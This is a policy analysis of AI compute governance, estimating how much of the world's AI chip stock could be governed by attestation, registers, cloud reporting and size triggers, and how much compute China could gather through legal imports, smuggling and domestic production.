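A 5% error in the estimate of the world's AI compute matters little for research on the industry's growth, but it is a serious problem for a regulator who subtracts governed compute from that total to find how much is ungoverned. If a register listed 19 million governed H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the estimated world total was 20.2 million, the ungoverned amount would be 1.2 million. If the true total were 10% higher, the ungoverned amount would be 3.2 million, and if it were 10% lower, the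 register would list more compute than existed. A total this uncertain can't show whether a single frontier cluster is missing from the register. The regulator would need direct evidence about the ungoverned chips, such as sales records, inspections or intelligence about particular buyers.

### Present, switched on, checked

A security feature governs a chip only if the chip has the feature, the owner has switched it on, and somebody checks the result. Counting every chip that has the feature therefore overstates how much compute is covered.

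Attestation, by which a chip proves its identity, is the most widespread feature relevant to governance. If all of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it, as the H100 and B200 do, Huang's figures imply that Nvidia had sold about 11.6 million H100-equivalents with attestation by October 2025, or 57% of all the AI compute sold by the end of that year. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because his figures omit two months of sales. Nvidia's chips alone could not have brought it much above 65%, since Epoch estimates that they total just over 13 million H100-equivalents, including older models. None of the Nvidia chips sold by then supported licensing.

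Sales data can't show how many owners use attestation, because owners decide whether to use it after buying the chips. Server operators would have to report their use, or the companies that verify attestations would have to publish how many distinct chips they see. The closest available indicator is the more than 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program monitors. They would make up 0.2% of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents if they were all H100s, or 0.5% if they were all Blackwells.

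Even this small share overstates how much compute is effectively controlled, because owners who installed the program voluntarily can presumably remove it. A cloud customer might also use attestation to protect its own data without any regulator seeing the result. Coverage by chip-based mechanisms that an owner cannot easily disable was therefore probably close to zero in late 2026.

Off-chip monitoring could add to the covered share without any of these features. Koopmanschap and Barten note that older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security but that devices measuring a server's power use and network traffic might verify them from outside. They consider it an open question whether such devices can handle every case. Inspectors would also have to know where the chips are before they could install the devices.

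### Locating chips and tracing their owners

Epoch searches news reports, satellite images, building permits and company announcements for large AI data centres. It then estimates each site's power and computing capacity from the equipment and construction it can observe. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this work had identified facilities holding 15% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. They describe the 20.2 million as a number of chips, but Epoch uses H100-equivalents as a unit of computing power.

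That share has since risen quickly. Epoch's June analysis puts it at 26% for the end of March 2026, or 5.2 million working H100-equivalents out of the 20.2 million sold three months earlier. By September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites. An older Epoch dataset, described in *AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), covered only 10% to 20% of aggregate performance as of March 2025.

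A rough check supports the September figure. The site data have since grown to 96 locations, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's mix of chips at the end of 2025 provided about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, these sites would hold about 14 million H100-equivalents, or 43% of the roughly 33 million that would have been sold by the middle of 2026 if growth continued at 2.6 times a year.

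Although the share of compute that Epoch had located rose by 18 percentage points between March and September, the amount it had not located also seems to have grown. The unlocated amount was 15 million H100-equivalents in March. In September it would have been more than 18 million, or 56% of a stock of about 33 million. The increase of about 3 million would fill thirty clusters of 100,000.

Most of the unlocated compute is probably not hidden. Epoch looks for the biggest sites first, so it is most likely to miss ordinary smaller data centres. Under an international agreement, Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners to declare most existing capacity and inspectors to search for whatever the owners omitted. Epoch's 44% is better understood as the share outsiders can find without the owners' cooperation. It isn't coverage as the term is used here, because outsiders who find a building know roughly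 how much compute it contains but not what the chips are doing.

Researchers can attribute far more compute to an owner than to a building. Epoch AI assigned 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78%, to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it assigned 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and the rest, about 3.4 million, to other owners. According to Epoch's *FAQ* on the ownership data, these other owners include smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy chips for their own use, government-backed projects and scientific laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

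According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data, Epoch estimates each large customer's share of Nvidia's revenue and assigns it a matching share of the chips. It did not trace individual chips from factory to buyer. If a customer accounts for a fifth of data-centre revenue, Epoch assumes that it owns about a fifth of the chips sold to buyers outside China, with a small adjustment for bulk discounts. This is a sensible way to study market concentration, but it can't show where a particular server is. The data also don't record which country the chips are in or who rents them. When an AI developer trains a model on a cloud company's chips, Epoch counts them as belonging to the cloud company.

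### Counting by chip, computing power, memory or site

The unit of measurement can substantially change the coverage figure for the same governed hardware. Huang's figures include 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs. If only the Blackwells were governed, coverage would be 43% by number of chips but 65% by computing power, because each Blackwell counts as about two and a half H100s. A register of serial numbers would normally give coverage by number of chips.

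The share of compute covered also depends on whether it is measured by computing power or by memory. The H200 is an H100 with 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory instead of 80, so Epoch treats the two chips as equal in computing power. In a data centre with equal numbers of each, governing only the H200s would cover half of the computing power but 64% of the memory. Memory matters most for running models and for reinforcement learning, where the speed at which chips can read their memory often limits the work.

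Total memory bandwidth, which measures that reading speed, has also grown faster than computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a March 2026 estimate of 70 million terabytes per second, after growth of 4.1-fold a year. A rule that governed only new chips would therefore cover a given share of bandwidth sooner than the same share of computing power. At those long-run rates, chips sold before the rule would hold 24% of the world's memory bandwidth after a year and 30% of its 8-bit computing power.

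Counting by site is useful mainly for planning inspections. The five largest of the 96 sites in Epoch's data have almost 4.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly 30% of the computing power at all 96, so a few inspection teams could cover a lot of compute by starting there. The ranking of sites depends on the measure. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the largest power capacity, at 1,037 megawatts, but Colossus 2 in Memphis has more computing power, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents compared with 0.82 million at New Carlisle. Epoch also treats buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them, so a site in its data is not necessarily a single cluster.

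Computing power is the best of these units for limits on training, because a regulator can compare it directly with the size of the training run it wants to prevent. The regulator would still need to count chips to check a register, and count sites to decide how many inspectors to hire.

### If every new chip were governed from today

Suppose that every AI chip sold from now on were governed and that nobody changed the chips already in use. If the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the older chips would make up 30% of the total (1 ÷ 3.3) after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three. Coverage would therefore reach 97% within three years, even though the chips in use today would remain ungoverned.

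The absolute amount of ungoverned compute would shrink only as old chips failed or their owners scrapped them. The table starts from 50 million ungoverned H100-equivalents and shows how many would remain if every chip lasted exactly three years or exactly six, the ends of the range that Epoch considers likely. It assumes that past sales also grew steadily, expanding the stock 2.6-fold a year. The percentages don't account for retired chips.

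| Years after the rule | Older chips' share if the stock grows 3.3× a year | Share if it grows 2.6× a year | Older H100-equivalents left, three-year life | Older H100-equivalents left, six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50 million | 50 million |
| 1 | 30% | 38% | 43 million | 50 million |
| 2 | 9% | 15% | 31 million | 49 million |
| 3 | 3% | 6% | 0 | 47 million |

If chips last six years, the older ones lose only 6% of their combined computing power in the first three years, because most were nearly new when the rule began. The remaining 47 million H100-equivalents would be enough for 470 clusters of 100,000 if somebody could bring them together. Coverage after three years would be about 94%.

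Slower growth in the stock of chips would make the percentage look worse without adding any danger. If the stock grew by only 50% a year, the older chips would still make up 30% of it after three years instead of 6%, even though there would be no more of them.

Delay, by contrast, adds to the ungoverned stock. At growth of 2.6 times a year, a rule that began one year later would leave 130 million H100-equivalents outside governance, and a two-year delay would leave about 340 million. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding their guarantee processor to leading chip designs would take one to four years. A simpler mechanism that was ready a year earlier could leave less compute ungoverned than a better one introduced later, provided it worked.

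Small gaps in the rule also accumulate. If 10% of new chips escaped it, they would add 8 million ungoverned H100-equivalents in the first year, 21 million in the second and 54 million in the third. By then the escaped chips would exceed the entire original stock, even with coverage at about 85%. The rule would also have to apply by date of manufacture or treat unsold inventory separately. Otherwise, chips in warehouses on the starting date would count as new despite lacking the mechanism.

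### How long AI chips last

The evidence on chip lifetimes is weaker than the precise figures in the table might suggest. Epoch says a typical lifespan is "likely between 3-6 years" but acknowledges that the exact figure is controversial. It expects many chips sold in 2023 or earlier to still be in service.

Failure rates put some limit on how quickly chips could be lost to breakdowns. One breakdown every half-hour in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs is about 17,500 a year. Even if each one permanently destroyed a different GPU, the cluster would lose 17.5% of its chips annually, and more than half would still work after three years. The actual loss is presumably much lower, since many breakdowns involve cables, software or parts that technicians can replace.

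Owners are more likely to retire chips because newer ones are cheaper to run. By Epoch's figures, a Blackwell GPU in a GB200 system does about 1.8 times as much computing per watt as an H100. A company with a fixed electricity supply can therefore get much more computing by replacing working H100s. Long-term rental agreements can delay replacement. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute this way, so Epoch assumes that the chips stay in its fleet for several years.

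These commercial reasons are a poor guide to what an actor who wants ungoverned compute will do. A state with spare electricity could keep inefficient chips running for as long as they worked, and could buy more from companies that were upgrading. Old chips might even gain value if all new ones carried restrictions. A regulator should therefore keep a chip in the ungoverned total until somebody has verified that it is destroyed or permanently disabled, even if its first owner has replaced it.

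## Who holds the largest clusters, and the case for covering only them

Tens of millions of ungoverned H100-equivalents would matter little if nobody could bring enough of them together for one training run, but a few companies already own enough for many. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by then. Their share was 63% in early 2024. With ownership this concentrated, a simpler approach might be to govern only the few large holders.

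### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the most AI compute, around 5 million H100-equivalents or roughly a quarter of the world total. Google's own TPUs provide almost 4 million of these (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Outside the five giants, the largest owner that Epoch AI names is CoreWeave, a neocloud with about 852,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 811,000 to 866,000). SpaceXAI, formed when xAI merged with SpaceX, had about 550,000. Together these seven companies own the 78% of the world's compute that Epoch can assign to named owners.

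The 71% has no confidence interval. Epoch AI says in its data notes that this means it has no probabilistic model for the figure, not that the figure is certain. Epoch put the five companies' share at "over 70%" in its April 2026 announcement, but at about two-thirds in a newsletter, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The gap between two-thirds and 71% is nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents, or almost nine clusters of 100,000. The bookkeeping error that Epoch corrected in April 2026 would be enough to explain the gap if all of the excess lay outside the five companies.

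Ownership may no longer be getting more concentrated. Nvidia told investors that its top five customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and that other customers led the growth. Epoch AI estimated the five companies' share at above 55% for the past year as a whole, but 53% for that quarter.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Conversely, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own far more chips than the laboratories use. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta needs many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of the five developers used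 for research, training and serving users in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five developers' total is about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's working compute depends on how long new chips take to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. The five developers' share would be 38% with the shorter delay and 51% with the longer one, and OpenAI's alone would be 11% or 15%. Epoch concludes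 that the five probably used less than half. That seems right but isn't certain, because if every estimate in the table were at the top of its interval, the share would be 55% even with the shorter delay.

A rule covering only the chips these developers use would therefore have left most of the world's AI compute outside governance. It would also have been difficult to apply, because chips can pass from one developer to another by contract. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. An inspector relying on a list of xAI's training sites would not have known that a competitor was using them.

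### How many sites could run a frontier-scale training run

Under the earlier assumptions, a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs 32,500 H100-equivalents, and one of 10<sup>27</sup> needs 325,000. A June 2026 table from Epoch AI lists 39 known sites with working chips, 38 of which had enough for the smaller run. At least nine companies owned chips at these sites.

Only six sites had enough compute for the larger run: Meta's Prometheus, Amazon's New Carlisle, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, Oracle's Abilene, and Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Atlanta and Wisconsin. Google owned more compute than anyone but had no site on this list. Its largest, at Pryor, fell just short, with about 310,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's projections at the time implied ten sites would have enough by the end of the year.

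The biggest sites have since grown well beyond what a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP requires. According to Epoch AI's latest data, Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, Abilene 1.019 million, New Carlisle 818,000, Prometheus 770,000 and Fairwater Atlanta 769,000. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could complete a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run in about 20 days if SpaceXAI and its tenants used the whole site for it. They probably wouldn't, since large data centres usually handle many jobs at once.

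These counts are minimums, especially for the smaller run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that the data mostly cover facilities planned to reach at least about 100 megawatts, with a lower threshold outside the United States. The computing equipment for a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP draws only about 47 megawatts. The June table also omitted some sites big enough for the run, such as one in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts at about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

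Counting owners gives a similar result. Each of the seven companies with individual estimates had a total of more than 325,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Few other private Western firms can have had as many. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true of computing power, at most two of the 15 could own 325,000 H100-equivalents, though each could own 32,500.

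At the end of 2025, probably around ten private actors could have completed a 10<sup>27</sup> run on their own chips, and several dozen could have completed a 10<sup>26</sup> run. One regulator can manage to watch ten firms, but would find it considerably harder to watch several dozen, some of them little known and spread over many countries.

### The argument for covering only large developers

O'Gara and colleagues think frontier AI systems are the most likely to bring new dangers. They took tests of existing models to suggest that the models gave limited but increasing help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Because so few organisations build frontier systems, O'Gara and colleagues consider governing these developers both more feasible and more desirable than governing everyone who uses AI hardware.

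O'Gara and colleagues recommend monitoring only the highest-risk hardware and exempting gaming GPUs, and much of their case concerns privacy. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which had a built-in way for government agencies to listen to voice messages. Objections about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues expect similar suspicion of monitored AI chips. Individuals and most companies can't afford a large system of advanced chips, so a rule limited to such systems would barely affect them.

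The difficulty of operating the controls is another reason for a narrow rule. Tamper-resistant casings could hinder repairs, and even rare false alarms would disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. Large developers have engineers to deal with this, but a university with a few servers may not. Under a narrow rule, a regulator also would not have to wait years for owners to replace their old hardware. O'Gara and colleagues especially value methods that can be added to existing chips, or to some subset of them. The chips at the largest sites are an obvious subset to begin with.

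Large sites are also difficult to conceal. Epoch finds them without any power to demand information. The computing equipment for a 90-day run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP draws 470 megawatts, more than half the average demand of San Diego. This argument is much weaker for runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find, as Epoch warns.

### What a short list leaves out

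How well targeted coverage works depends on which short list the regulator chooses. The table applies three possible lists to the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, assuming perfect governance of everything on each list.

| Chips covered | H100-equivalents covered | Left outside | A large holding left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the five leading developers use | 6.1 million | 14.1 million | Google's other chips, about 3.4 million |
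| Those that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave own | 12.9 million | 7.3 million | Meta, 2.3 million |
| Those that the seven largest named owners hold | 15.7 million | 4.5 million | Tesla, 120,000 |

Listing developers by the chips they currently use performs worst, because Google and Meta could each move chips from other work to their AI laboratories without buying or renting any. Meta has already started to do something similar. Outside estimates suggest that it split its AI compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommendations in mid-2025, and later that year it made frontier AI a much higher priority. A list of chip owners would cover the chips used for other work from the start.

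Even a complete list of the seven owners would omit the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner. Chinese companies hold some of these, which is a separate problem. The other 3.4 million would be enough for ten simultaneous runs of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or about a hundred of 10<sup>26</sup>, if somebody could combine them. Epoch AI believes that neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of the Nvidia chips in this group. Another part belongs to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own. These projects provided 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

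Tesla shows that these owners can be large. It reported 120,000 H100-equivalents of training capacity in September 2025, mainly for self-driving cars. If Tesla could link them all, it could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 24 days. Tesla is not a leading language-model developer and may never want to be one, but its chips could do the work, and a buyer or a government could repurpose them.

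This problem may not fade even if the leading laboratories take a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years, but the compute outside these two companies would grow more than elevenfold.

### Renters and newcomers

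Cloud companies complicate matters because developers can train on clusters they don't own. They can also rent from several providers at once, as OpenAI and Anthropic routinely do. OpenAI added Google to its suppliers in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Each provider knows only what it has rented out, so only the customer knows the total. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that splitting work across several data centres or providers makes it hard for a verifier to see the full computational effort. They add that developers are very interested in training across separate clusters, which could greatly increase the number of companies whose hardware matters.

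Renting enough chips for a frontier run is currently difficult. Strong demand from the leading laboratories pushed up the price of GPU time by about 30% in early 2026, and a newcomer seeking hundreds of thousands of linked chips would have to compete with customers who spend tens of billions of dollars a year. This competition is a bigger obstacle for private actors than for states, and it would weaken if demand for AI fell and left cloud companies with idle clusters.

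New clusters can also appear faster than officials would normally update a list. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its data show no working chips at Meta's site in Temple, Texas, in mid-November 2025 and about 170,000 H100-equivalents on 9 December. The chips presumably took longer than that to install, because Epoch's estimates jump when it judges that a building has begun operating. Even so, an annual inspection could find an empty building one year and, the next year, a cluster that had already finished a large training run.

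The companies at the frontier change too. xAI trained Grok 2 on Oracle's chips. By early September 2024 it had its own data centre, Colossus 1, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents and was then the largest known AI data centre. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, whose training run was then the largest known. A list of the biggest chip owners from early 2024 would probably have missed xAI. Some developers with far less compute, including the leading Chinese laboratories, are also globally competitive, according to Epoch AI (2026). A regulator who copied the list of developers in Epoch AI's estimates of chip use would omit them, because it covers only five American developers.

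### Reporting by cloud companies and triggers based on size

Governments could make cloud companies report their large customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a "Know Your Customer" scheme, similar to banks' identity checks, and argues that without a scheme like this the US government can't tell how China is using compute. The same method would suit domestic oversight, because a few providers could supply most of the information. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave owned about 64% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, including nearly all the machines that OpenAI and Anthropic were renting.

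For this to work, one office would have to add up each customer's rentals across all providers. The reporting threshold for each provider would also have to be well below the size of the run that the regulator wants to prevent, because a customer could split a run that needs 32,500 H100-equivalents evenly among four providers and rent only 8,125 from each. Reporting would still miss companies that train on their own chips, such as Meta, SpaceXAI and Tesla, and providers in countries that didn't take part.

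A size trigger would cover many of these owners, because the law would apply to anyone whose cluster exceeded a stated computing power rather than to named companies. While it was in force, Executive Order 14110 required owners to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

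The order's trigger for reporting clusters was too high to catch everyone who could train a model above its reporting threshold for models. The trigger, 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, is about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, enough to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days. A developer with a third as many could complete the run in three months without reporting the cluster, but would still have had to report the model. That gap is tolerable in a system that relies on developers to be honest. To stop a dishonest developer, the trigger would need to be below 32,500 H100-equivalents, and probably close to 10,800, the lower end of the earlier range for a 90-day run.

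The trigger should also count an owner's chips across all sites. If it had applied only to individual sites with at least 325,000 H100-equivalents, Google would have been exempt in June 2026, even though Epoch AI had located about 1.7 million of its H100-equivalents at 13 sites. A combined total would include Google immediately. It would also include some owners whose chips are too scattered for one training run, but they could easily show this to an inspector.

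The remaining difficulty is timing, because an owner who reported only after passing the trigger might already be training. Colossus 1 went from about 25,000 H100-equivalents to 100,000 in roughly three weeks in 2024. Building the data centre itself takes longer, although Epoch AI notes that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. A duty to report planned capacity when construction begins, and large chip orders when the buyer places them, would give officials months to arrange monitoring. They would have much less time if a firm filled an existing building with chips it already owned.

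## How much compute a rival state could assemble outside governed channels

Reporting duties and size triggers bind only owners whom a government can inspect. A rival state can refuse inspection, and it can order every company on its territory to hand over chips for a single project. China is the case with the most data, because American export controls have given analysts a reason to count its chips since 2022. Even legally imported chips count as ungoverned here, since nobody outside China verifies where they are or what they compute. Chinese companies also rent machines abroad, which need a separate count because the Chinese state can't seize them.

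### Legal imports and the H200

ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents from American companies through 2025 (90% interval 395,000 to 570,000). This is its firmest estimate, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Nearly half of the total comes from the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, each with about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. The H20's large memory bandwidth makes it better suited to running models than to training them. Another 116,000 are H800s. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these, less than 2%, to train V3.

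Early in 2026, Nvidia's H200 looked likely to become China's largest source of new compute, at perhaps 60% of the year's additions. In January the US Commerce Department began reviewing H200 export applications case by case, and it later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. But Beijing wanted its technology companies to buy Chinese chips and restricted imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips to China but gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

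Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would pay for 80,000 to 96,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 counted in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have recorded most of the sales in other quarters or not yet recorded them, or the Hong Kong count may be too high. The discrepancy matters because 600,000 H200s could complete about 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days. Hong Kong is Chinese territory, so it is mainly Beijing's import policy that keeps those chips from mainland developers. An estimate of what the state could gather in an emergency should include them unless the sellers have since taken them back.

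### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. The estimate comes from two simulations that repeatedly draw random values for the uncertain inputs to produce a distribution of possible totals. One starts from chips that disappear from legitimate supply chains, and the other from chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip must pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

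To estimate how much hardware was diverted to China, Epoch collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported 50,000 more GPUs than Nvidia counted at its sites. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

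The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch assumes that about 25% of smuggled compute is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by 25% would give 1.1 million, but the reductions bring the median down to about 530,000. Epoch's main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, while a note gives 10% to 60%.

Epoch estimated resale by multiplying the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024, it used a range of 38 to 150 vendors, each usually selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added about a fifth for chips that buyers obtain without a vendor. The resulting median is 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

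Epoch averaged the draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to diversion. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the interval and raises the median. The combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than either simulation's interval does, so the published range is probably too narrow at the lower end.

Epoch nevertheless considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000. The estimate depends heavily on how one counts the two big cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing the $2.5 billion of purchases in the Supermicro case with the roughly $510 million of shipments to China that prosecutors specifically describe. Counting only the smaller sum and leaving out Megaspeed would cut the 282,000 figure to about 60,000. That is too strict because, according to the indictment, most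 of the servers went to China.

The strict count helps to explain Nvidia's view that smuggling is insignificant. The company told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases show diversion of less than half of one per cent (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). If that is a share of the 13 million H100-equivalents Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, half of one per cent is about 65,000. But court cases are poor evidence of how much smuggling goes undetected. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced another case, over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly went to China in 2023 and 2024. That is about 10,000 H100-equivalents at the 2025 price of an H100 server, and the case is not on Epoch's list.

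Two earlier estimates are lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch's. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that China received 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk added a simulation for 2025. The table gives all three in H100-equivalents, using Epoch's conversion for the CNAS estimate.

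| Estimate | Smuggled in 2024 | Smuggled in 2025 | Total for both years | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – | 13,000–599,000 (2024 only) |
| ChinaTalk | from CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The totals differ less in chips (378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch) than in computing power, because Epoch assumes that smugglers carried newer models. Their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch used CNAS's inputs in its resale simulation. Single news stories can also change the results substantially. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

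SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gives a much higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Tom's Hardware converts this into 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by counting only the GPUs' own power, which would be between 2.1 million and 3.8 million H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis did not explain its power figure. If that figure also covers the rest of the server and other computing equipment, the total falls to between 1 million and 1.8 million H100-equivalents, close to the top of Epoch's interval. The estimate dates from November 2026, so it presumably also includes chips that arrived after Epoch's cut-off.

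Nobody has a comparable estimate for 2026 alone. According to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, assumed in its projections that smugglers would bring in 276,000 chips, or 4% of planned American production. Depending on the chip models, that would be about 280,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Expansión also reports that black-market prices had doubled within months, which could reflect tighter supply or stronger demand.

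### Chinese production and the memory limit

Chinese companies had produced chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100s by the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk (90% interval 560,000 to 1.1 million). Huawei's Ascend chips accounted for roughly 700,000 of that total. Many of these chips contain foreign parts. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, from TSMC in violation of export controls. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found South Korean memory.

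An AI accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply its processor with data quickly enough. HBM consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Nvidia buys HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The United States has restricted exports of advanced HBM to China since the end of 2024, and the Chinese manufacturers CXMT and XMC are only beginning to make it in volume.

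Chinese buyers stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before the export restriction took effect. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement and enforcement. Huawei's 910C chip uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. In a study of Huawei's production, Epoch AI estimates that by the start of 2026 the company had enough stacks left for only 280,000 more, or about 215,000 H100-equivalents, and would use up those stacks during the year. A count of finished chips can easily miss stockpiled parts, which a state can turn into working hardware without importing anything.

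Epoch expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half would use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can already make in quantity. Another 430,000 would depend on stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and HBM smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 on newly smuggled HBM. Only the remaining 240,000, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, would use Chinese-made HBM. Huawei's total output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch expects from Nvidia. Epoch estimates that with Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

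Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. With enough memory, those chips would provide about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, over four times what Epoch expects Huawei to produce. But Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026, because China would make enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000. The later forecast of 1.5 million is higher mainly because Huawei designed a chip around the slower memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning, so the extra chips may be less useful than their arithmetic speed suggests.

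Huawei's output could grow much faster after 2028. Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. Smuggling more HBM could raise output sooner, but even smuggling ten times what Huawei is expected to get from Chinese suppliers in 2028 would yield only about 11 million H100-equivalents. That much HBM would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch calls the scenario implausible.

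These comparisons with Nvidia matter a great deal for commercial competition but much less for preventing a dangerous run. A state could fall further behind its rivals even while adding ungoverned compute equal to one per cent of Nvidia's 2028 output every year. That would be about a million H100-equivalents a year, enough for three 90-day runs of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at once.

### Compute rented abroad

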